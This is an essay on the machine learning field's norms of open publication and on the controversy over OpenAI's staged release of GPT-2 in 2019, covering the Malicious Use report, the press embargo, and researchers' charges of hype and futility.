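# How machine learning researchers reacted when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on grounds of safety

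## How machine learning researchers shared their work before 2019

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its language models, which are programs that can write text. In February 2019 it announced a model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it. It offered the next model, GPT-3, only as an online service. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the details of how it had built the model out of the accompanying report, citing both competition and safety. Many researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, objected to these decisions. Some suspected a publicity stunt or a cover for commercial secrecy, and some thought withholding a model achieved nothing because others would soon build the same thing. Others defended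 OpenAI. The dispute was over the field's custom of sharing models. In 2018, researchers expected a colleague who had built a good model to give it away.

### What goes into a language model

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Training means running the program over a great deal of text and scoring its predictions. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

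A neural network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. According to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million weights and Google's BERT had 345 million. Both models are from 2018.

A program that predicts the next word well can also write, by adding a likely next word to the text and predicting again. It is a good starting point for other tasks too. Its predictions can be checked against the actual next word in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand and builders can use whatever text they can collect from the web. To keep lowering the penalty for wrong predictions, the model has to learn grammar first and then something about the world that the text describes. Researchers call this long, expensive stage pre-training. A much shorter round of training,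 called fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a particular task, such as answering questions or sorting documents by subject.

A lab that has finished such a model can publish a paper on it and release the code, the training text and the weights. Anyone with the weights and the short piece of code that defines the network's structure can use the model, fine-tune it for their own purposes, and check the headline results by running the same tests. The lab cannot recall these files once people have downloaded them. Some checks require more than these files. To find out whether the test questions had appeared in the training text, for example, a sceptic would need that text. Replication, which means rebuilding the model independently, requires the most: the training code or a good enough description of it, the same or similar data, the settings that made training work, and paying a large computing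 bill, because the lab cannot pass on the computing power it used.

### The open-publication norm

Machine learning researchers publish more at conferences than in journals. They submit papers, typically of about eight pages, to meetings such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where other researchers review them on scientific merit. Authors often post the same paper on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, which may not yet have been reviewed. They can insist on a citation, but the conference system gives them no control over how others use the work, and Shevlane notes that patents, the obvious alternative, are not widely used. Publishing also helps researchers' careers, because advertisements for research jobs ask for papers at the main conferences and company laboratories sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions.

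The open-publication norm is the expectation that researchers will promptly publish their papers and share the code, data and models behind them. Shevlane compares code to a biologist's lab notebook, since sharing it lets others repeat the experiment. But repeating it may take weeks of computation and thousands of dollars, and the price rises with the size of the model. In those cases other researchers expect the weights as well, because most readers can only afford to test a paper's claims about a model by running the finished version. Sharing a model therefore allows a scientific check, but it also gives a working system to anyone who wants one. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treated first as objects of knowledge and only later as possible hazards, and that the customary arrangements took no account of risks to society.

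He bases the dissertation largely on 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. He admits that those who answered his emails were probably more interested than most in risk or in publishing, and that a number of them seemed defensive with an outsider. What he reports about opinions is therefore less reliable than his account of the routine, much of which is visible on the conferences' web pages.

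Google followed the routine when it released the language model BERT. BERT's designers hid some of the words in a text and trained the model to restore them from the words on both sides. On 2 November 2018, two of the designers, Devlin and Chang (2018), announced in *Open Sourcing BERT* that Google was publishing the code, including the pre-training code, along with several finished models and a paper. BERT had just set the best results on eleven language tasks, and on one well-known test of question answering it scored 93.2% where people scored 91.2%. Devlin and Chang told readers that they could now train a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor. They thought that most language researchers who used BERT would never need to pre-train a model from scratch. Their announcement has no passage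 on misuse. BERT was less worrying to release than a model that writes fluently, because training a model to fill in blanks suits it to reading tasks but leaves it ill-suited to producing text. But earlier that year OpenAI had released its first GPT, which was trained to predict the next word instead.

In spring 2018, many researchers felt strongly enough about openness to boycott a new journal. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, was preparing to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019 and planned to charge readers a subscription. On 28 April 2018, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, released a petition whose signers promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatures by the morning of 1 May. *Why are AI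 Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quoted *Science* magazine's count of about 3,000 by 15 May, most of them academic computer scientists.

The signers wanted journals that charged neither readers nor authors. They had a precedent from 2001, when the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned and founded a free one, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Dietterich, who had spent six years in charge of the older journal, described the new one as still the most prestigious place for a long paper in the field. He argued that open access helps students and universities that cannot pay, and speeds up science because anyone anywhere can build on the latest work. He also claimed that the field had "embraced openness in publishing papers, software, and data sets".

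The publisher replied that a selective journal costs money to run and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. It also said it encouraged authors to post preprints and share code. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, admired the researchers' stand but doubted the economics, because "systematic quality control is labor-intensive, and that costs real money".

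Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash as evidence of historically strong norms of openness. It is good evidence of such norms for papers, but less clearly for models. One reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article named Geoffrey Hinton, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among the signers, and gave Google or Facebook as the employer of three of the four. Another asked sarcastically why scientists who had left universities for such companies objected so much more to a subscription fee than to turning their own work into corporate property. The question is fair, though it comes only from a blog comment. The signers were objecting to a publisher's charges, and a lab that kept its model to itself but posted a free paper about it would not have broken their pledge.

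Not everyone followed the norm of sharing work openly. Google and Facebook researchers published work based on in-house datasets that the companies did not share. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or labs always published systems that others could run, and that they often left out some of the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. Labs were already choosing what to release, often for practical and commercial reasons, but almost nobody gave public safety as a reason for withholding something.

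### The case for publishing less

Some defenders of openness also worried about misuse. In 2016 Goodfellow, already a well-known researcher, wrote on the question-and-answer site Quora that the most important issue in AI safety was malicious use, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm. Until then, discussion of AI safety had centred on future systems whose own goals might go wrong. Goodfellow pointed out that a system can do exactly what its operator wants and still do harm. Shevlane found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI".

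*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) turned this worry into a question about publishing. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in 2017 and came out in February 2018, two months before the boycott. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other 24 included researchers from Stanford, Yale, a security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group. Three worked at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who now runs its rival Anthropic. Many of the 26 studied AI's effects on society and did not build models for a living, so much of the pressure to rethink the field's habits came from people who would not have to change how they worked.

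They pointed out that the same AI system can often be used for good or harm. Attackers may struggle to get powerful computers or drones, but software is easy to copy, and other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks of publication. Sharing every new capability by default therefore gives better tools to people who want to commit fraud or spread propaganda. They asked whether AI researchers could delay publishing some findings, or not publish them at all. Their model was computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in important software customarily tell the maker first and publish after there has been time to fix it.

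Brundage and colleagues treated openness as a scale, from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the algorithm, to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a lab shares, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to recreate the result. That makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and legitimate applications. They gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which might be too risky to publish in full because a criminal could use it for tailored fraud.

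Brundage and colleagues listed several arrangements for others to investigate, two of which are directly relevant to what OpenAI did later. One was pre-publication review, a serious assessment of a work's possible harms before it is published. The other was central access licensing, now called API access, in which customers use a model on its owner's computers, under the owner's terms, without receiving the code. The owner can limit the speed of use and forbid abuse in the contract. Brundage and colleagues also noted the drawbacks of this arrangement. It shuts out well-meaning researchers along with criminals, a determined user might reconstruct the model by querying it enough, and it concentrates power in the hands of whoever owns the computers. Some people at the Oxford workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

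The report was tentative about adopting any of these measures. It proposed no specific solution, listed the benefits of openness, and asked whether formal risk assessment might be premature. It also questioned whether restricting code could fully work on its own, given imperfect compliance and the possibility of espionage. To the extent that AI researchers already held results back, it said, the usual reason was intellectual property, such as the fear that a competitor would publish first. It warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and said that anyone who adopted new restrictions should explain them publicly so that others could judge the reasons. Three of the report's authors were from OpenAI, and critics accused the company of using safety as an excuse in this way when it released GPT-4 five years later.

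In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit, published its Charter, a short statement of principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter's one sentence on publishing, OpenAI said that it currently published most of its research, "but we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This was firmer than anything in the Malicious Use report because a lab was predicting its own conduct, but it was still a prediction. Elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI makes outright commitments, such as to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help it instead. On publishing, it did not set a test for what it would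 withhold or say who would decide.

The text names no author and credits feedback from many people inside and outside the company. Tech Brew, describing Amodei's private notes, reports that he pressed for the clause about helping a rival, but this is not evidence of who wrote the line on publishing. Clark is the clearest link between the lab's public statements and the earlier report. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a House of Representatives subcommittee on 18 April that he was OpenAI's strategy and communications director. He said he would focus on ethics, the workforce, and measuring and forecasting AI.

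According to Shevlane, OpenAI was then the only prominent AI lab publicly arguing that it should eventually publish less. An OpenAI employee who had worked on the Malicious Use report later told him that "talk is cheap" on publication norms, and that doing something about them was harder.

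## OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full model, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a new language model, GPT-2, and said it would not release it in full. Ten months earlier, it had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would make it publish less. Seven staff members described what the model could do and explained the decision in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

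### A scaled-up GPT

OpenAI built GPT-2 by making small changes to the design of its first GPT. The new network was more than ten times larger, and OpenAI trained it on more than ten times as much text, again to predict the next word.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied the announcement, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wrote that existing scrapes of the web contained too much unintelligible text. They instead collected only pages behind links that had earned at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit. They removed duplicates, and also removed all of Wikipedia because many language tests draw on it. The resulting dataset, which they called WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

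OpenAI trained four versions of the model, which differ in how many layers and weights the network has. The weight counts in the paper were wrong, so the same model may appear as "117M" in one article and "124M" in another. In a later note alongside the code, OpenAI attributed the wrong counts to an unspecified error.

| Layers | Weights as first stated | Corrected count | Available on 14 February 2019 |
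|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 117 million | 124 million | Yes |
| 24 | 345 million | 355 million | No |
| 36 | 762 million | 774 million | No |
| 48 | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | No |

In the paper, the name GPT-2 refers only to the largest of the four models, though most people now use it for the whole family. The smallest was the same size as the first GPT, and the second smallest was the same size as the largest BERT, which Google had already released publicly.

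The larger versions of GPT-2 predicted text much better than the smallest. Researchers usually compare language models by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 100 does as well, on average, as one that gives each correct word a probability of 1 in 100. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read a good deal of what came before. The previous best perplexity on it was 99.8. The smallest of OpenAI's four models scored 35.1 and the largest 8.6, and OpenAI estimated that people would score roughly 1 to 2. OpenAI released only the smallest model, so it withheld much of the improvement.

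The largest model set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests without any training on the tests' material. It could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate a little, without being trained for those tasks. Radford and colleagues called its summaries rudimentary and thought its performance on practical tasks without such training was still far from usable.

The blog post drew attention for a different ability, writing. In the best-known sample, OpenAI's staff gave the model two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report. It named the species Ovid's Unicorn, gave the animals four horns instead of one, and invented a Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. As Shevlane observes, the model had learned that a scientist working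 in the Andes might well have such a name and employer.

Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported that the unicorn story took ten attempts. OpenAI admitted choosing its samples by hand, although it thought them fairly representative, and said that a good one usually took a few tries. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or the singer Miley Cyrus, about half the attempts were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects the model could do badly. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A spammer would have had to throw away a lot of text, but discarding bad text is much quicker than writing good text by hand.

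### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Along with the blog post and the paper, OpenAI published the weights of the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. Shevlane writes that the public repository contained some of the code needed for training. This probably conflicts less with OpenAI's account than it seems to, because generating text and training both require the code that defines the network.

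The small model came with a standard open-source licence that let people do almost anything with it. OpenAI had added a line asking users to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label what they made with it. Shevlane doubts that anyone could enforce this line and knows of no attempt to do so. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him in 2021 that the lab had considered using licences to prevent misuse, but that they would not work against, for example, an authoritarian government.

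Google had shared much more when it released BERT three months earlier, and people expected something similar from OpenAI. A private company has no duty to help others copy its product, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019) that OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, with an academic paper, and that academic publishing requires enough detail for others to check the results.

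It was not clear in February whether OpenAI would ever release the larger models. It promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and wrote in an early version of the notes accompanying the code that it was "still considering release of the larger models". The term "staged release", meaning releasing models from smallest to largest with time to study the effects in between, first appeared in a May update to the blog post. By November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, stated that the lab had chosen a staged release process and begun it in February. The original post was less definite, and Shevlane thinks that the decision at first looked like a partial release, with a hint that OpenAI might reconsider.

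### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2 listed some good uses for similar systems, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. It also listed harmful ones: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, and producing abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI's main argument was that a program able to write fluent text to order would make it cheaper to harass people and spread falsehoods, which political groups already did with fake accounts and teams of people. Researchers had made images, audio and video easier to fake, and OpenAI thought the public would have to become more sceptical of text as well. It gave no estimate of how much cheaper disinformation would become, and no evidence that anyone was planning to use a language model for it. Solaiman and colleagues later acknowledged that OpenAI had been unsure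 how best to characterise these risks.

OpenAI also made an argument in the post that did not depend on GPT-2 being harmful. It believed that AI researchers would eventually have to decide when to publish and when to hold back, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long been trying to do, and it offered its own decision as a case study. It quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing less and said that the concerns it had foreseen might be beginning.

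OpenAI called both the decision and its discussion of the decision an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could rebuild the model and publish it. It claimed only that the policy would reduce the number of organisations able to do so at first, giving the field more time to talk. It did not propose to slow the research itself, because the techniques behind GPT-2 were too central to AI to restrict without slowing the whole field. It wanted governments to monitor the spread and effects of such systems more systematically, so that later decisions could rest on better evidence.

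### How the staff reached the decision

Most of what outsiders know about the discussions inside OpenAI comes from Shevlane's dissertation. It covers three attempts to change how AI researchers share their work: the release of GPT-2, the paid interface to GPT-3, and ethics rules at conferences. He interviewed people who designed these schemes and researchers affected by them, mostly for about an hour each, and collected thousands of tweets. He gave most interviewees gender-neutral pseudonyms, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give any one of them. He says he was studying the research field, not OpenAI's internal politics, which he lacked the access to study. His account of the decision to withhold GPT-2 depends on a few members of staff, chiefly a senior one he calls Cameron.

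According to Cameron, OpenAI usually decided how to release something after many of its staff had played with it. Staff played with GPT-2 during 2018, while it was still in development, and some began to call it deepfakes for text and ask whether they should worry. Cameron remembers general confusion, and people saying "don't release this before the midterms", the US congressional elections of November 2018. Another interviewee also mentioned the political background, including misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

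The worry grew as the model improved during training. Around December or January, Cameron was in an airport generating false news stories about Theresa May and Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Startled by how good they had become, Cameron posted some to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and the colleagues became much more alarmed. Cameron gave at least part of this account in 2020, more than a year later, but according to Mitchell, the samples OpenAI published did include a news item about Cyrus shoplifting.

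OpenAI had another motive besides fear of misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", and that the staff had asked themselves what would happen if they took a stance and departed from the default. Robin, from the policy team, agreed that it was partly symbolic. Cameron reasoned that progress would keep getting faster, so the field should start changing its habits while this still looked like a joke, or it would not be ready in five years when it mattered. The post's second argument makes the same point less bluntly. Cameron's account is believable partly because it is awkward for a lab to admit this after telling the public that a model might be misused. A researcher who thought GPT-2 harmless could accept all of it and still object to OpenAI's choice of GPT-2 for the demonstration.

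Google's work partly influenced the timing of the announcement. On 29 January 2019 two Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related network design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. On a standard test using Wikipedia articles, GPT-2's perplexity of 17.5 narrowly beat Transformer-XL's record of 18.3. Cameron and others at OpenAI assumed that Google would release its work without any public discussion of misuse, and concluded that they should speak first and frame the subject. Shevlane thinks the plan needed this head start, because there is no point in withholding something that others have already published. But a lab that wanted credit for a breakthrough would also have hurried, and Cameron's account is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

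### The embargo and the headlines

OpenAI told journalists about GPT-2 before it told other researchers. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the lab had emailed information to selected journalists who agreed not to publish before a set time. Such embargoes are routine, but OpenAI also let some of the journalists try the full model, which is less common. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* describes how *The Guardian* fed it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and also printed a fake news article that the program had written in 15 seconds. VentureBeat generated text with it too.

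Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI had consulted some outsiders, and it thanked several people for comments on drafts of the post, including Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University. But Gardner's complaint was about testing the model, which is different from reading a draft.

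The phrase "too dangerous to release" dominated the coverage. *The Independent* ran Cockburn's article on 15 February under a headline that attributed the phrase to the model's creators. Gizmodo used the same words, as did TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. Mitchell called another headline of this kind overwrought. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) was more measured.

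Headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a natural if crude summary of OpenAI's announcement. The announcement did not use the word "dangerous", but it said OpenAI was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications. The headlines left out OpenAI's uncertainty, the smaller model that anyone could download, and the fact that much of the concern was about later systems. Jack Clark, the lab's policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he estimated would take "one or two years" (Datanami, 2019). He also told the magazine that testers had quickly found it easy to generate "malicious-esque" content (reproduced on the blog beSpacific).

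OpenAI later tried to correct the impression that it knew GPT-2 to be dangerous. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they had only not been completely sure the model was safe, and were worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2 in particular. The Next Web still blamed OpenAI for sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems. The blog post has the same problem, since it switches between GPT-2 and "large language models" without marking the difference.

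The Next Web credits Clark with sentences from the announcement, but seven people signed it: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. None of its sentences can be credited to one of them alone. Dario Amodei was also an author of the paper, but a remark about the dangers of GPT-2 attributed to him personally must come from a source other than the announcement.

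## What researchers objected to in 2019, and OpenAI's replies

Most critics of OpenAI's decision, on Twitter and Reddit and in blog posts, focused on its claim that people might misuse the full GPT-2. They paid less attention to its argument that the field needed publishing norms and time to develop them. Later in February 2019, the podcast This Week in Machine Learning & AI (TWIML) hosted a live-streamed panel with several of these critics and two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage. The hosts hoped for more nuance than 280 characters allow, according to TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). In October, CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, said that the model had been newsworthy but that OpenAI's way of releasing it "really caused a firestorm".

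### Whether GPT-2 was anything new

Zachary Lipton, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the world had lost its mind over GPT-2, which he considered a routine result. On his blog, Approximately Correct, Lipton (2019) listed the advances that had come just before it. In 2018 researchers had released ELMo, a pair of large language models that improved results on many language tasks, and Google had followed with BERT. That December, another Google team had trained the same general kind of network on piano music, and Lipton, who has a background as a musician, was taken aback by how well the pieces held together. After that, he found a program that could write a coherent page interesting but not surprising. He wrote that GPT-2 was good work, and the sort of advance he would have expected within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong labs.

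Others made the same point as a joke. Shevlane quotes a researcher who noted on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a test of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points of perplexity and added, "So it's dangerous now."

GPT-2's lead was small on that test, which used Wikipedia text. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the critics with other results in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. On LAMBADA, a test with long passages, GPT-2 had cut the best perplexity more than tenfold, while another recent design, the Universal Transformer, had scored 136 (lower is better). Even the narrow win on Wikipedia impressed him, because the previous record-holder had trained specifically on Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 had not. He conceded that between 2% and 9% of the test collection overlapped with GPT-2's training text. Zelikman thought that most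 language researchers did not really dispute GPT-2's performance, but objected that OpenAI had achieved it by adding data and computing power to a known method.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, accepted the complaint that GPT-2 had no new algorithm but didn't think it mattered much. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he wrote that nobody had known how strong a scaled-up model would be until someone built one. He had worked on conversational programs and remembered searching through their output in late 2016 for a single plausible-sounding sentence. He did not think a colleague would have believed him if, the day before the announcement, he had shown them the unicorn story and said a machine wrote it. Some people suspected that GPT-2 was reciting memorised passages, but Lowe pointed out that OpenAI had checked this and found that GPT-2's samples shared fewer phrases with its training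 text than ordinary human writing from the same collection did.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods on which models like GPT-2 rely. The day after the announcement, Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics with a "nothing to see here" attitude were missing the point. He argued that academics in the field reward technical novelty while everyone else cares how a technology might affect them, and he reported that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He had been warning people about the misuse of language models for some time, but few took notice until OpenAI showed what such a model could write.

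A reader who runs a communication research centre at Northwestern University made much the same point in a comment on Lipton's post. He had followed machine learning since the 1980s but had not known that programs could now write so coherently. Lipton agreed that the public ought to know, but thought a splashy press release was a poor way to tell them.

GPT-2's defenders have the better evidence that it was a real advance, since its gain on long passages was large by any standard the field used. But the question matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests, because OpenAI's case for new publication norms required only that capable text generators were on the way. If tens of labs were a month or two from building one, as Lipton believed, the need for those norms was more urgent.

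### The charge of hype

Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using GPT-2's danger as clickbait. François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the episode a publicity stunt and irresponsible fear-mongering, VentureBeat reported. The well-known researchers Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht made jokes about it, as did Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. In a tweet he labelled as trolling, LeCun wrote that every new human could potentially spread fake news and asked whether people should therefore stop making babies. The Next Web collected that tweet along with one from a user who suggested that OpenAI, which was already closing off its research, should rename itself "AIGatekeeper".

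Lipton thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to win attention for immature work, often by playing up safety concerns. As an example, he cited coverage in *The New York Times* of the finding that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns to do the wrong thing, which he considered obvious. The big news stories about GPT-2 had also appeared at the same moment as OpenAI's announcement. But he found it plausible that OpenAI's staff had read the fake articles and felt genuinely worried. He had been worried himself since 2015, when he trained networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

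Jack Clark repeated OpenAI's reasons on Twitter. He added that OpenAI had partly wanted to have this discussion, because nobody had settled how to assess the risk of a system whose abilities only show up in testing, or who should assess it.

Lowe gave the fullest defence, after disclosing that he had been an intern at OpenAI for part of 2017 and knew some of the people involved. He conceded most of the circumstantial evidence, agreeing that OpenAI plainly cared about its reputation, had invited journalists to write about the model, and as a non-profit could expect publicity to bring in donations. On how outsiders could know that it wasn't mainly after money and influence, he wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." He believed OpenAI because he knew many of its staff personally, which is a fair reason for him but doesn't help people who don't know them.

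He also argued that even if greed drove OpenAI, the issues it had raised deserved a serious answer, because sooner or later somebody would build something that people could badly misuse. He was disappointed by the sarcasm of famous researchers because newcomers absorb it. He had easily picked up such judgements himself as a master's student.

Lowe is right that a bad motive would not affect OpenAI's argument about customs. Lipton's objection does bear on it, and would apply even if everyone at OpenAI had been sincere. When a reader quoted OpenAI's passage about giving the community more time, Lipton replied that if OpenAI wanted a serious discussion of malicious use, it should have examined the underlying social problems and the real threats, and that a publicity stunt was "the wrong vehicle". The Next Web was too bleak in concluding that events had proved this right, with researchers arguing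 about overblown headlines instead of release ethics or the detection of fake text. Lowe started a blog just to write about GPT-2, Howard and Zelikman wrote at length about when a lab should release a model, and the panel argued about it in public for an hour. OpenAI did get some of the discussion it wanted, though many of the field's most prominent people responded by making fun of OpenAI.

### Why a warning sounded like a boast

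Shevlane's explanation for the hostility does not depend on what OpenAI intended. A lab can usefully withhold a model only if it has identified something risky that the model can do and that is not already widely available. So a lab that says it is withholding a model because of the risk also implies that it has done something nobody else has, which is how researchers claim credit. Many researchers took OpenAI's decision as an attempt to pass off GPT-2 as a breakthrough.

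Shevlane argues that building a new and powerful capability is often enough both to earn a lab credit and to create a risk, so the lab can hardly announce its achievement without also announcing the risk.

Claims that a new model is dangerous look exaggerated because of how the field publishes. Most of the credit for a conference paper goes to its first and last authors. A DeepMind researcher complained to Shevlane that this discourages people from joining large projects, because everyone in the middle of the list gets almost no credit. Progress therefore comes in many small steps. A specialist who has read last month's paper sees this month's as a slight improvement on it, and will find it strange to hear that the new model is the first dangerous one.

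University researchers also had a long-standing complaint that company labs were better at marketing their papers and collected more citations than the work deserved, at the expense of academics on the same topics. Then OpenAI let journalists try the full model before other scientists had seen it. One researcher asked people to "stop and reflect on how reporters knew about this work longer than other scientists". Even Lowe agreed that media attention to industrial labs is unfair to researchers elsewhere.

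Researchers also worried about the field's reputation. Many fear an "AI winter", in which investors and governments, disappointed by inflated promises, stop funding AI. One compared overstating progress to running up a credit card debt that the whole industry will have to repay. On this view, OpenAI had used up credibility that belonged to all researchers. Shevlane observes that researchers are happy to teach the public that today's systems are unreliable, but much less happy for anyone to tell the public that the speed of progress is a risk. One person he quotes thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model and wrong only in how it explained the decision and in explaining it to the media first.

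Shevlane based his interpretation on interviews and tweets, and he did not set out to measure how many researchers felt this way. His account explains why researchers would have reacted in much the same way to a sincere warning, so their reaction is poor evidence that OpenAI was insincere. The account cannot show that OpenAI was sincere either, since a lab seeking credit would have made the same announcement.

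He also notes that if a lab must point to a new risk to justify withholding a model, it has no reason to withhold one over a risk that many existing models share, however serious that risk may be. OpenAI wrote about fake text because BERT was clearly weaker at generating it. Someone could also use a large language model to sort through and monitor what other people write, but GPT-2 was little or no better at that than models already in circulation.

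### The futility objection

Several critics thought that anyone competent could make what OpenAI was withholding. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two". A professor at another American university tweeted that he saw nothing to stop others from doing the same as OpenAI, and that people would have to learn to live with AI fakes. On the panel, Anandkumar said that withholding the weights would not help because so much was already public, including OpenAI's own paper and blog post.

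Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. OpenAI had trained its first GPT on eight graphics processors in a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights. Howard assumed that OpenAI's improved software would roughly cancel out the extra passes over the data, so a copy would need 80 processors for a month. That meant renting ten eight-processor servers from Amazon, each at $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to put them in for about $20,000.

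He drew two conclusions from this, one in favour of withholding the model and one against. The first was that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to catch up, which gave everyone some time to prepare. He compared a sudden release to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, which exploits a flaw that nobody has had time to fix, and he wasn't sure he wanted such threats to become normal in AI. The second was that $100,000 is a barrier to students and small companies but hardly one to a foreign government that wants to swing an election, and he thought such a government was the most likely abuser.

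Zelikman also conceded that he expected a copy to appear online within a few months, and that the corporations and governments with the most to gain from the model were the most able to build their own.

None of this contradicts OpenAI, which had claimed only to reduce, for a while, the number of people who could copy the model. The futility objection holds only if a delay of a few months is useless, and that depends on what people do with the time. The critics had a point here, because OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but had not said what would have to happen before the model was safe to release. Zelikman would have preferred a delay of fixed length, but he did not think lawmakers and researchers could deal with the consequences in any particular number of months. He also suspected that a plain refusal would get more attention than a conditional one.

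The objection is also weak when people use it against changing the field's customs at all. According to Shevlane, researchers who dislike restrictions argue that nobody can hold AI back, and seldom that it is harmless. A doctoral student at a large Canadian lab told Shevlane that all his own work was probably going to be pretty harmful, but that he carried on because somebody else would do it if he stopped. When enough people reason like this, their belief makes the prediction come true. OpenAI wanted to change this habit, so pointing out that it exists is no answer. The field could find out how many groups would hold back at one lab's request only by trying, and several groups were soon working on copies.

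### Photoshop and the case for telling everyone

Hugh Zhang, an editor of The Gradient who did research on language at Stanford, made the most developed argument that secrecy was the wrong defence. His article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as atom bombs and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that governments have to restrict the materials and instructions for nuclear weapons because knowing about the weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know it exists.

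Zhang's example was photo editing. Stalin had his enemies executed and then removed from photographs, and the deception worked because few people knew photographs could be altered. Now even schoolchildren can alter them with Photoshop, but Zhang thought this had done society relatively little harm because everybody knows about Photoshop. He expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

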